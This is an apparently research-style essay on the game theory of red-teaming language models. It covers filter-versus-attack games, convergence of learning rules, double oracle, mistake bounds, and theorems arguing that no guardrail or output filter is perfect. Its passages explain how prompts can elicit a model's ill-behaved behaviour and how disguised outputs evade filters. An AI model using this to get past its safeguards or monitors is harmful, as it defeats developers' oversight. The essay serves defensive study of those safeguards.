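To apply the private rule, a player needs to know how each strategy would have done against the opponent's latest proposal, but sees only results against the average of the opponent's proposals so far. The player can recover the missing numbers by subtraction. In the two-filter game, suppose the attacker's private rule proposes attack A in the first round and attack B in the second. The attacker sends attack A in the first round and an even mixture of A and B in the second. Each filter lets through 35% of that mixture. The developer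 doubles these rates and subtracts the first-round rates of 10% and 50%. This leaves attack B's success rates, 60% against the A filter and 20% against the B filter.

With a suitable no-regret rule, the gap from equilibrium after *T* rounds is at most 4 ln(*d*)/*T* when each side has *d* strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After about 920 rounds with ten strategies a side, neither player could gain more than one percentage point by switching strategies. With a million strategies a side, reaching that point takes about 5,500 rounds. Halving this bound takes twice as many rounds, whereas halving Robinson's bound for fictitious play with ten strategies a side takes about 262,000 times as many. A developer who patched once a month would need about 77 years to complete 920 rounds, so the result is mainly relevant to automated training.

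The method also assumes that each player sees how all of its strategies would have done, including those it did not use. A developer running one filter sees only what gets past that filter. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) studied players who see only their own results, not the opponent's choices. They proved that no rule can guarantee that the strategies in use approach equilibrium faster than about *t*^(−1/4), where *t* is the number of plays, although the average strategies can approach it at a rate of *t*^(−1/2).

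An opponent becomes harder to learn from as it approaches equilibrium. If the attacker sends attack A 60% of the time, the A filter lets through 30% of attacks and the B filter 38%, so the developer can soon tell which is better. If the attacker sends attack A 51% of the time, the rates are 34.5% and 35.3%. The difference is a tenth as large, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many attempts. At equilibrium both filters let through 35%, and the developer can't learn from the results which to prefer.

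Seeing the opponent's choices removes this penalty. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, gave a rule under which the strategies in use converge at a rate of *t*^(−1/2). The players estimate the payoff table from what they have seen, solve a regularized version of the estimated game, and play the solution for a long stretch before updating. A developer can log every request it receives, but to use this rule it also needs somebody to grade the answers, because the log doesn't show which attacks succeeded.

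A play in these results is a single attack attempt, so the slow rates are less discouraging than they look. Ignoring constants, a million attempts would bring the gap down to about 3% at the slower rate and 0.1% at the faster one. The rule of Hait and colleagues needs only about log *t* updates in *t* plays, so few of those attempts would require a new patch. But measuring how exploitable a strategy is can require playing other, bad strategies, which a developer would want to do on a test system rather than with the public.

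Players who take turns can also use regret matching, which gives each strategy a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, meaning how much better that strategy would have done than the player's actual choices. Strategies with negative regret get zero probability. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied a version that adds half of the latest regret as a forecast. When the players take turns, their strategies converge to a single equilibrium, although the paper gives no rate. The paper also constructs a game in which the same rule, from the same starting point, converges if the players take turns but stays away from equilibrium if they move at the same time.

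| Result | What each player sees | Gap for the strategies in use | Factor by which plays must grow to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | How every strategy would have done | 1/*t* | 2 |
| Hait and colleagues | Own result and opponent's choice | *t*^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Fiegel and colleagues | Own result only | *t*^(−1/4) | 16 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | How every strategy would have done, taking turns | Shrinks to zero, no rate given | Unknown |

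### When the attacker follows some other rule

All four results require both players to use the prescribed method. Suppose that in the *xy* game the developer uses extragradient while the attacker takes ordinary gradient steps. The developer's forecast of the attacker's next position, *x* + 0.1*y*, is exactly right, so the developer responds just as it would if it had waited for the attacker to move. This is equivalent to taking turns, and players who take turns in this game circle forever.

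The averaging method of Cai and colleagues fails more visibly. If the attacker sends only attack B in the second round, instead of its average, the developer sees success rates of 60% against the A filter and 20% against the B filter. Doubling these and subtracting the first-round rates gives 110% and −10%, which are impossible. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track its regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule if the regret grows faster than it should. The player then keeps a guarantee about its average result but loses the one about its current strategy.

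Some convergent rules lack even that guarantee. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analysed a rule in which each side's trial step is close to a full best response and its real step is small. When both players use it, the gap shrinks at each step by a constant factor that depends on the game. They also proved that it is not a no-regret rule. Against some opponents, a player using it does worse than a fixed strategy would have done, and the average shortfall per step does not shrink to zero.

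No learning rule can do nearly as well as the best response in every round, whatever the attacker does. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin each round to choose between attacks A and B. The right filter for each attack would let through 10% of one and 20% of the other, an average of 15%. Any filter the developer chooses without seeing the coin lets through 35% on average, and no amount of learning lowers that figure.

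Convergent rules are therefore more useful for training a defence than for predicting what outsiders will do. A developer that trains both the attacker and the defender can make both follow the rule. If they settle on the equilibrium of the filter game, the developer can deploy the mixture that uses the A filter 37.5% of the time, and attackers using A or B will get through 35% of the time, whatever they want and however they learn. The mixture does not guarantee that rate against a third attack that was absent from the training.

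Training real models this way raises a further difficulty, because the proofs rely on a property of payoff tables, or on something slightly weaker. In a payoff table, a player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it gives to its strategies. Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, and its behaviour is not linear in those. Gidel and colleagues point out that such a game may have no equilibrium in which each side uses a single network. De Montbrun and Renault mention research showing that the optimistic method can get stuck in a region that contains no resting point.

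There are exceptions. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proved convergence for a wider class of problems that it calls coherent. Roughly, coherence requires that the players' gradients never lead them away from the solution from any point. A developer would probably struggle to check this for a language model with billions of parameters.

### Whether red-teaming is zero-sum

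Real contests can behave as if refusing a harmless request were a win for the attacker, as the scoring rule of Liu and colleagues assumes, even though that rule looks artificial. Suppose the developer loses *S*, the attack success rate, plus a penalty *c* for the harmless requests its defence refuses. The attacker gains *S* minus *e*, a penalty for its own effort, so the two payoffs do not sum to zero.

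However, *c* depends only on the defence and *e* only on the attack. Adding *c* to the attacker's payoff does not change which attack is best, because the choice of attack does not affect *c*. Likewise, subtracting *e* from the developer's losses does not change which defence is best. Both sides therefore behave exactly as they would in a zero-sum game where the attacker gains, and the developer loses, *S* + *c* − *e*. The convergence results for zero-sum games still apply.

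In the filter game, suppose the B filter refuses so many honest requests that the developer considers the refusals as bad as a 10-point rise in attack success. At equilibrium, the developer still uses both filters exactly as often as before, and 35% of attacks still get through, but the attacker reduces its use of attack A from 50% of attempts to 37.5%. Each side's equilibrium probabilities are the ones that leave the other side indifferent between its options. The attacker does not care about refused honest requests, so the developer's probabilities stay the same.

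The equivalence fails when the two sides rank the same successes differently. A developer may regard help with a weapon as thousands of times worse than an embarrassing joke, while an attacker who wants publicity may prefer the joke. Account bans can also make it fail, because the attacker loses something that the developer does not gain, and whether a ban happens depends on both the attack and the defence. When a researcher reports a jailbreak for a reward, both the researcher and the developer benefit.

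Having many attackers is not a problem in itself, because Cai and colleagues' result also covers networks of two-player games, as long as all the payoffs sum to zero. But if attackers trade jailbreaks with each other or compete to be first, the game may no longer belong to this class.

Designers sometimes give up zero-sum objectives on purpose. Gidel and colleagues describe a widely used version of generative adversarial networks whose two objectives don't sum to zero, because this reportedly gives stronger gradients early in training. AdvGame, a method for training language models against an attacker, also uses non-zero-sum objectives. So concern for honest users does not by itself make red-teaming lose the advantages of a zero-sum game, and the variety of attackers' goals is the bigger obstacle.

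### Games where no simple rule can settle

A developer usually knows what it wants to prevent but can only guess what attackers want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that this ignorance alone can prevent convergence. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Nearly every rule discussed so far is uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with only one equilibrium.

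One example has three players with two strategies each. The first player wants to choose differently from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the basic version, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose each strategy with 50% probability. If the third player's payoff for one of the two ways of differing from the first rises from 1 to 1.1, the first player's equilibrium probability of choosing one of the strategies rises to about 52.4%, while the other two players stay at 50%.

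The first player's payoffs are the same in both versions, so when the other two players are at 50%, the first player cannot tell which version it is in. An uncoupled rule that converges in both versions must therefore leave the first player's probability unchanged at 50% and at 52.4%, and by the same reasoning at every probability close to 50%. This means the rule does not correct a small deviation by the first player.

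The same is true of the other two players. Near an equilibrium, deviations grow or shrink at different rates in different directions, and those rates add up to the sum of each strategy's effect on its own rate of change. That sum is zero here, so deviations cannot shrink in every direction, and the equilibrium is unstable.

Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can converge in two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can find an equilibrium in pure strategies, if one exists. They find it through a form of search, which could take a very long time in a game as large as red-teaming.

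A result that looks stronger covers rules that use every player's payoffs. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that in some games no deterministic, continuous, memoryless rule converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point. Their main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If play always converged to the loop, the rule would gradually shrink the whole space of strategies onto it. No continuous motion can do this, because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies doesn't.

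The result also holds for approximate equilibria, where neither side can gain more than about 0.09 by changing its strategy alone, with payoffs running from 0 to 1. This version covers a range of games near the original, so it does not depend on a single unusual game.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom helped prove the theorem, qualify it considerably in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. The rock-paper-scissors variant is degenerate, meaning it contains coincidental ties that almost any small change in the payoffs would remove. The theorem also defines convergence strictly, requiring a measure of progress that improves until play reaches equilibrium and has the same value everywhere on the loop. If play only has to end at some equilibrium, every game has a convergent rule, which is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it.

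One objection is that a player who can calculate such a step has already solved the game, and Biggar and colleagues make this precise. Given the direction of a single step, a computer can quickly find any equilibrium that lies on the line ahead. Calculating the step must therefore be as hard as finding an equilibrium, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method can find one in every game. A second family of convergent rules, which divides the space of strategies into regions around the equilibria, is also hard to compute.

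Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no rule with quickly computable steps converges in every game. More exactly, they conjecture that such a rule would provide a fast method for finding equilibria. This isn't obvious, because the rule might need an astronomical number of steps. They prove a weaker statement about rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress, and show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the full conjecture. The missing proof matters little to a developer, because the known rules that converge in every game require the developer to have solved the game already.

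These are worst-case results, and typical games may settle more easily. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) covers games without ties that have at least one pure equilibrium. It shows that when there are many players with few strategies each, a very simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of these games. In each period, every player either switches to a best response or, with some probability, stays put. Red-teaming instead has few players and an enormous number of strategies. A substantial share of games of that kind may lack the property that makes the rule work, and the filter game has no pure equilibrium to reach.

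### What the type of game allows

The most favourable case is a potential game, in which a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. If there are finitely many strategies and players improve one at a time, play must stop, because the quantity cannot rise forever. The filter game is not a potential game, because it has a four-step cycle in which every move improves the mover's payoff. A quantity that rose with each of those moves could not be back at its starting value when the cycle ended.

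A company can bring its internal loop closer to a potential game by rewarding its red team and its patch team for the same thing, such as fewer successful attacks by outsiders. The two teams then have no incentive to keep countering each other. This doesn't change outside attackers' goals, so their contest with the company can still cycle.

In zero-sum games, a company that controls both attacker and defender in training can aim for a defence that settles. Against outside attackers, it can rely on the protection of an equilibrium mixture it has already found, or on a no-regret rule's guarantee about average performance.

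In other games, even the averages may not approach a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the results that hold without special structure are about a weaker concept, coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. When all players use no-regret rules, their record of play approaches the set of these patterns but may not settle on any one of them.

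A developer that uses a no-regret rule keeps its own part of this guarantee even if nobody else uses one, but how much protection it gets depends on the defences available. If each defence would have let through half of the attacks, the developer is guaranteed to stop only half.

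## When patches accumulate: limits on the number of rounds

The two-filter game cycles because each patch undoes the previous one. If a developer could keep every old fix in force while adding new ones, each successful attack would permanently rule out some defences. Under demanding conditions, this limits how many attacks can ever succeed, whatever the attacker does. Some available defence has to be correct, patches must not undo earlier ones, and each patch has to stop more than the attack that prompted it.

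### How many mistakes a learner can make

Suppose a developer has 1,024 candidate filters and knows that one of them is correct, meaning that it blocks every attack and passes every honest request. For each request, the developer runs it through all the remaining candidates and follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, the developer discards every candidate in it, which removes at least half of those remaining. Ten mistakes reduce 1,024 candidates to one, so the developer makes at most ten mistakes over any number of requests. With *N* candidates, this halving rule limits the developer to at most log₂ *N* mistakes.

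Without the vote, a developer who deploys any single candidate that fits the evidence so far could make 1,023 mistakes, because each mistake might rule out only the deployed candidate. The developer also has to find out about each mistake, since an attack that succeeds unnoticed rules out no candidates and can keep succeeding.

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes a version for systems that write answers. The candidates are possible standards for a good answer. After each prompt, the learner sees one good answer but isn't told whether its own was acceptable. It still makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes.

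These limits can be too large to be useful. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so the halving rule allows up to 16 billion mistakes. At one patch a month, reaching that limit would take about 1.3 billion years.

In 1988 Nick Littlestone found the exact limit on the number of mistakes, which counting candidates often overestimates. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) explains it with a tree of an adversary's moves. The adversary presents a request, and after the developer answers, it declares the opposite answer correct. It then follows the branch for the correct answer to the next request. It can continue as long as at least one candidate agrees with every answer declared correct so far. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path has a candidate that agrees with all the answers along it. It equals the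 number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

To stay within this limit, the developer divides the remaining candidates into those that would block a request and those that would pass it, and follows the group with the higher dimension. If that answer is wrong, only the other group remains, and its dimension must be lower than *d*, the dimension of all the candidates before the mistake. If both groups had dimension *d*, placing the request above their two trees would make a tree of depth *d* + 1, which is impossible. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) adapts this argument to a related learning problem.

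Some infinite collections have a small dimension. If exactly one input in an infinite set is dangerous, a filter that starts by blocking nothing makes one mistake, which reveals the input to block. If at most 50 inputs are dangerous, it makes at most 50 mistakes.

Other collections that look just as simple have no limit. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a cutoff, but the developer doesn't know the correct cutoff. The adversary sends a request scoring 0.5. If the developer blocks it, the request turns out to be honest, so the cutoff must be higher, and the next request scores 0.75. If the developer lets it through, the request turns out to be an attack, and the next one scores 0.25. The adversary can keep halving the remaining range this way, so the developer is wrong every time, and some cutoff always fits the evidence. With only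 *n* possible cutoffs the limit is log₂ *n*, so a score stored in 32 bits allows at most 32 mistakes.

Real attackers can't choose where the correct cutoff lies, so this is a worst case. If requests arrive at random, a developer who keeps the cutoff between the highest known honest score and the lowest known attack score makes fewer than 30 mistakes on average in a million requests. The adversary's requests also keep getting closer to the correct cutoff. After ten mistakes, the range still in doubt is less than 0.1% of the scale, so if no request fell that close to the cutoff, the developer would make no mistakes after the tenth.

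The perceptron, a learning rule from the 1950s, uses a gap of this kind. It represents each request as a list of numbers *x* and blocks the request if a weighted sum *w*·*x* is positive. After missing an attack, it adds *x* to the weights *w*, and after blocking an honest request, it subtracts *x*. Suppose every *x* has length at most *R*, and some correct filter, with weights *u* of length 1, scores every attack at least γ and every honest request at most −γ. Then the perceptron makes at most (*R*/γ)² mistakes.

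The proof bounds the length of *w*, which starts at zero, from below and above. Each mistake raises *w*·*u* by at least γ, so after *M* mistakes the length of *w* is at least *M*γ. The perceptron corrects *w* only when *w* misclassifies a request, so each correction adds at most *R*² to the squared length of *w*. Therefore *M*²γ² is at most *MR*², which gives the bound. If *R* is 1 and the margin γ is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many numbers describe each request. Attackers shrink the margin when they make harmful requests look more like honest ones, and at a margin of 0.01 the limit rises to 10,000.

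### Learning from an attacker

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) applied these limits to classifiers under attack. The attacker can alter each input in ways that the developer cannot list in advance, such as any change to a photograph that a person wouldn't notice. The developer can instead query an attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled input, a perfect oracle either returns an altered input that fools the classifier or certifies that none exists.

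The simplest of their algorithms is close to the find-and-patch loop. It submits the training examples to the oracle one at a time, updates the classifier after every successful attack, and repeats until no attack succeeds in a complete pass. The number of successful attacks cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension of the set of possible classifiers, so the loop must end if that dimension is finite. With enough training examples, the finished classifier also withstands attacks on nearly all new inputs from the same source. If the dimension is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee this from a perfect oracle alone.

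The same limit applies when a developer has already released the classifier and updates it after every successful attack, even if the attacker knows the current version and keeps changing methods. More ordinary data may not lower the limit much. For a classifier with a million possible cutoffs, the limit is about 20 successful attacks, and Montasser and colleagues proved that some attacker can force about 10 even if the developer knows exactly how ordinary inputs are distributed.

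These guarantees assume that one of the possible classifiers withstands every attack. Without that assumption, a simple algorithm still guarantees an error rate under attack of roughly twice the best achievable. If the best classifier fails on 5% of inputs, the algorithm's classifier fails on at most about 10%. A more elaborate algorithm approaches 5%, but the number of oracle calls it makes can grow exponentially with the number of training examples.

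A red team is also an imperfect oracle, since it can miss attacks that exist. The developer can still release a version that has survived a long enough run of attacks, but the guarantee then covers only that red team, and only if it doesn't adapt. A stronger attacker may succeed far more often.

### Remembering strategies on both sides

In the filter game, each attack sometimes gets through each filter. A developer who discarded every filter that had let an attack through would soon have none left. The double oracle algorithm avoids this problem by keeping old strategies and changing how often each side uses them.

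McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it to plan a robot's route through a building where an opponent had placed hidden sensors. Each side starts with one strategy. The algorithm finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies collected so far. Each side then looks through all of its possible strategies for a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the collection. The algorithm solves the enlarged game and repeats, stopping when neither side can improve. In the filter game, starting with the A filter and attack A, it takes three rounds:

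| Round | Filters collected | Attacks collected | Success rate at the small game's equilibrium | New strategy added | Bounds on the full game's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 10% | Attack B | 10–60% |
| 2 | A | A, B | 60% | B filter | 20–60% |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 35% | None | 35% |

The lower bound is the success rate against the developer's best response, and the upper bound is the success rate of the attacker's best response. When the bounds are equal, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

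Every round except the last adds at least one new strategy, so the algorithm must end if both sides have finitely many strategies. In the worst case, it adds every strategy and takes longer than solving the full game directly. McMahan and colleagues expected it to leave out many strategies, such as routes that take the robot far out of its way. In their tests, on maps with up to about 60,000 cells, the algorithm took between 14 and 47 rounds.

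The number of possible inputs to a language model is finite, but too large for that to mean much. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that the double oracle algorithm typically needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in games far too large to list. But they also constructed games in which the algorithm takes extremely long to find a very simple equilibrium.

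In one of these games, each of two players names a whole number below *n*. The higher number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is exactly one higher, and a tie scores nothing. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number allowed. But the best response to any mixture of numbers is at most one above the largest, because a bigger jump loses the extra point, so the largest number collected rises by at most one per round. If *n* is a million and the starting numbers are random, the larger of the two averages about two-thirds of a million, so reaching the equilibrium takes at least about 333,000 rounds on average. Red-teaming would resemble this game if every patch did just enough to beat the latest attack, and every new attack did just enough to beat the patch.

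Reaching an approximate equilibrium can take far fewer rounds than reaching an exact one. Zhang and Sandholm also describe a game in which one player picks a string of *k* binary digits and the other tries to guess it. Reaching an exact equilibrium takes about 2^*k* rounds, because nearly every string has to enter the game. But after 200 rounds, the guesser's chance of winning is within about one percentage point of its equilibrium value.

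*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles for games where nobody can calculate a best response. A neural network learns an approximate best response through trial and error, and simulated play estimates the new strategy's payoffs against the old ones. Responding only to the opponent's latest strategy is a special case of this method, and in the filter game it produces the four-step cycle. When training finds no improvement, the developer can't tell whether the game is solved or the training was too weak.

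### What a broader filter is worth

Suppose the developer in the filter game builds a third, broader filter. It lets through 12% of attack A and 18% of attack B, but refuses some honest requests. The developer considers those refusals as bad as a rise of *c* percentage points in attack success. As long as the attacker doesn't care about honest users, the game still works like a zero-sum game, so it has the following equilibria:

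| Cost of the broad filter | Filters used at equilibrium | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *c* below 2 | Broad filter only | 18% |
| *c* between 2 and 20 | Broad filter on 5/6 of requests, B filter on 1/6 | 18.3% |
| *c* above 20 | A filter on 3/8 of requests, B filter on 5/8 | 35% |

The attacker prefers attack B against the broad filter. The B filter lets through 20% of attack B, so the developer loses 20 points with it, compared with 18 + *c* points in total with the broad filter. If *c* is below 2, neither side gains by switching, so the loop can stop.

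If *c* is between 2 and 20, the developer has to mix the B filter and the broad filter. When it uses the B filter on a share *b* of requests and the broad filter on the rest, attack A succeeds 12 + 38*b* percent of the time and attack B succeeds 18 + 2*b* percent. The two rates are equal when *b* is 1/6. If *c* is above 20, the broad filter isn't worth using, because its total against the even mixture of attacks from the original game is 15 + *c*, and the old filters already hold the total to 35.

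In the middle range, a developer who patches only against the latest attack never chooses the broad filter, because the best response to each attack is its matching filter. Even a developer who starts with the broad filter drops it after the first attack, enters the old four-step cycle and lets through 35% of attacks on average. Only a developer who considers both attacks together has reason to choose the broad filter. If *c* is 10, the double oracle algorithm adds it in the third round, because its loss against the even mixture of attacks is 25 points, compared with 35 for the old filters. One round later, neither side can improve its result.

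Reducing a broad filter's wrongful refusals can therefore improve security, even if the filter stops no more attacks than before. If the developer reduces them enough to lower *c* from 21 to 19, the equilibrium attack success rate drops from 35% to 18.3%.

### Whether a correct defence exists

The mistake bounds apply only if some defence blocks every attack and allows every honest request. A system that refuses every request meets the first condition, but several theorems suggest that no defence can meet both for a general-purpose language model.

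Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, with a small weight α on the ill-behaved part. Each sentence of a prompt can make the ill-behaved part a better explanation of the text so far, and so increase its weight. If the two parts are distinguishable enough, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost exactly like the ill-behaved part. To bring the model's average behaviour score within ε of the ill-behaved level, the prompt needs at most

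(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences, where β measures how much evidence one sentence can provide about which part produced it. The theorem holds for every α above zero, so training that only makes bad behaviour rarer leaves a way to bring it back.

Patching looks especially weak because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models in Meta's Llama family. If log(1/α) is 20 and β is 10, α is about two in a billion, and a prompt of about 2.6 sentences brings the score within 0.01. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt to only 3.3 sentences. If the same training also doubled β, the prompt would shrink to 1.6 sentences. Wolf and colleagues found some sign that training raises β, which was about five times higher in a model trained on human feedback than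 in the version without that training, but they leave the general claim as a conjecture.

In their experiments, a Llama 2 chat model lost its agreeable behaviour after roughly the predicted number of sentences. They had to use separately trained models to stand in for the two parts, and they tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not help with anything dangerous. The theorem assumes that the attacker can write a long enough prompt. The required length grows as α falls, though slowly, so a limit on prompt length could in principle protect a model.

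Filters that check a model's answers face different obstacles. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way when run. A filter therefore couldn't correctly judge every program a model might write if those programs could be any length, but real models have length limits.

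Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. If a model can disguise an answer in any way the user describes, a harmless-looking text may carry harmful content to a user who can decode it. A filter required to block every text that might be harmful after decoding must block either everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any such disguise and that the filter doesn't know which ones the user can reverse. It also sets a very strict standard, since a developer could reasonably ask how likely a text is to hide something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that users can assemble something harmful from individually permitted parts, which a filter may miss if it judges each answer separately.

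*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce every possible text, a perfect output filter exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rules. Otherwise every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a developer who corrects these errors one at a time will never finish. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

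A filter can have infinitely many possible errors and still rarely make one in use. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate, and that a perfect filter exists for any fixed limit on output length, though it might be impractical to find or run. They also prove that a monitor can enforce some rules perfectly by checking an agent's actions instead of judging its text. The developer must be able to list the forbidden actions, observe every action and stop the forbidden ones in time. A rule against sending money might meet these conditions, but a rule against sending misleading e-mails would not, because the monitor would have to judge the text.

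In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) constructed a model and a set of harmful prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, so the model has time to solve them and the filter doesn't. A second theorem, about output filters, holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it applies where harm itself is very hard to recognise.

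These theorems show that some models defeat every efficient filter, but they don't show that deployed models do. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but note that attacks on cryptography have often looked artificial before someone carried them out. The model in their prompt theorem recovers the harmful request before acting on it. A different model could refuse at that point, which supports their conclusion that safety has to come partly from inside the model.

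Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) offer weaker evidence from an experiment in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They put several kinds of filter around a range of language models and increased the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero in every case. They measured harm with a keyword rule, which can count harmless text as harmful, so some of the remaining harmful outputs may be measurement error.

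The theorems give good reason to doubt that any useful defence is correct on every input, and therefore to doubt that the mistake bounds apply to language models as a whole. They provide little information about the cost of getting close to full correctness. That cost is *c* in the filter game, and none of the theorems gives a value for it.

### Whether patches last

The mistake bounds count each discarded candidate once. If a new patch can reopen an old hole, the same attack can succeed repeatedly, and the bounds no longer apply.

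Even a small amount of forgetting can stop progress. In an invented example, each patch closes one hole but has a 1% chance of reopening each hole that earlier patches closed. Once 100 holes are closed, each patch reopens as many holes as it closes, on average. A system with 50 holes will probably end up with all of them closed, but one with 300 will hover around 100 closed and 200 open for practically as long as the developer keeps patching.

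Language models lose safety training when developers later train them for other purposes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. It finds that existing methods for reducing forgetting also preserve safety training effectively. Some of these methods store examples from earlier tasks and keep using them in training. The study covers training on new tasks, so it doesn't show how often one safety patch undoes another. Forgetting isn't inevitable, since Go programs trained against a series of attacks have retained their earlier defences.

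A developer can also test each new version against every stored attack and reject any version that fails. This restores the condition that the mistake bounds need, at least for the stored attacks. But passing versions become harder to find as the number of stored attacks grows, and in the filter game no single filter would pass.

### Whether a patch stops more than one attack

With 1,024 candidates, the halving rule needs at most ten patches because each one rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. If each patch ruled out 10% of the remaining candidates, the developer would need 66 patches. At 1%, it would need about 690. A patch that blocks only the exact wording of one jailbreak rules out almost nothing, because an attacker can reword the request in many other ways.

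There is some evidence that patches to language models generalise. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained a defender over repeated rounds against an attacker that kept developing new strategies. The defender became more resistant to the kinds of attack it had seen and to some it had not. But the mistake bounds apply only if every patch rules out a substantial share of what remains, even when an opponent chooses the attacks. An attacker who knows how the developer patches can look for attacks whose fixes block as few others as possible, so results on a fixed set of unseen attacks probably overstate how quickly patching will close the remaining holes.

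## When new weaknesses arrive as old ones are closed

The mistake bounds assume a fixed set of candidate defences, and the filter game has the same payoffs in every round. Real products change as developers release new models, connect them to e-mail and web browsers, and sell them for new uses. A chatbot that reads no outside content has no prompt-injection holes, but it may gain many when its developer lets it browse the web. So the number of open holes can stay level or rise even if every patch lasts and stops a wide range of attacks.

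### How many holes stay open

A simple model illustrates the balance. In each round, the developer finds and fixes a fraction *d* of the open holes, each fix creates *r* new holes on average, and the next release adds *m* more. If *S* holes are open at the start of a round, the number open at the start of the next is

*S* − *dS* + *rdS* + *m*.

Fixing removes a net *d*(1 − *r*)*S* holes per round. If *r* is below 1, the stock settles where this equals *m*, at

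*S* = *m* / (*d*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose each round's release adds 20 holes, the developer fixes a quarter of the open holes per round, and one fix in five creates a new hole. The number of open holes then settles at 20/(0.25 × 0.8) = 100. A developer who starts with 300 open holes fixes 75 in the first round, creates 15 and ships 20 more, which leaves 260. The gap between the count and 100 shrinks by a fifth each round, so about 121 holes are open after ten rounds. In the long run, the developer has to fix 25 holes a round to keep the count at 100.

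If *r* is 1, every fix replaces one hole with another, and the stock rises by 20 holes each round without limit. If *r* is 1.2, fixes open more holes than they close, and the stock grows by 5% plus 20 holes each round. Even when *r* is below 1, the stock can keep growing if the product does. If each release adds 5% more holes than the last, the stock eventually grows by 5% per release too. The stock shrinks to zero only if *r* is below 1 and new releases stop adding holes.

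Better searching lowers the stock, but in the long run it doesn't change how many holes the developer fixes per round. If *d* doubles to 0.5, the stock eventually settles at 50, and the developer fixes half of it each round, which is again 25. Before that, the developer fixes 50 holes in the first round after the improvement, then 40, then 34, and the number gradually returns to 25. A jump in discoveries can therefore come from a better search rather than a worse product, and a later fall doesn't mean that the holes are running out.

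### Why rare holes last

In the model, every hole is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a product has 100 easy holes, each with a 50% chance of discovery per round, and 100 rare ones, each with a 1% chance. No new holes arrive. The developer finds about 51 holes in the first round and about one in the eleventh, a drop of 98%. But about 90 of the original 200 holes are still open, nearly all of them rare, and finding half of the remaining holes takes another 69 rounds.

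Rare holes also make up most of the stock when new holes keep arriving. If each release adds 19 easy holes and one rare one, and fixes create none, the stock settles at 38 easy holes and 100 rare ones. Rare holes are then 72% of the stock, though they are only 5% of the holes added.

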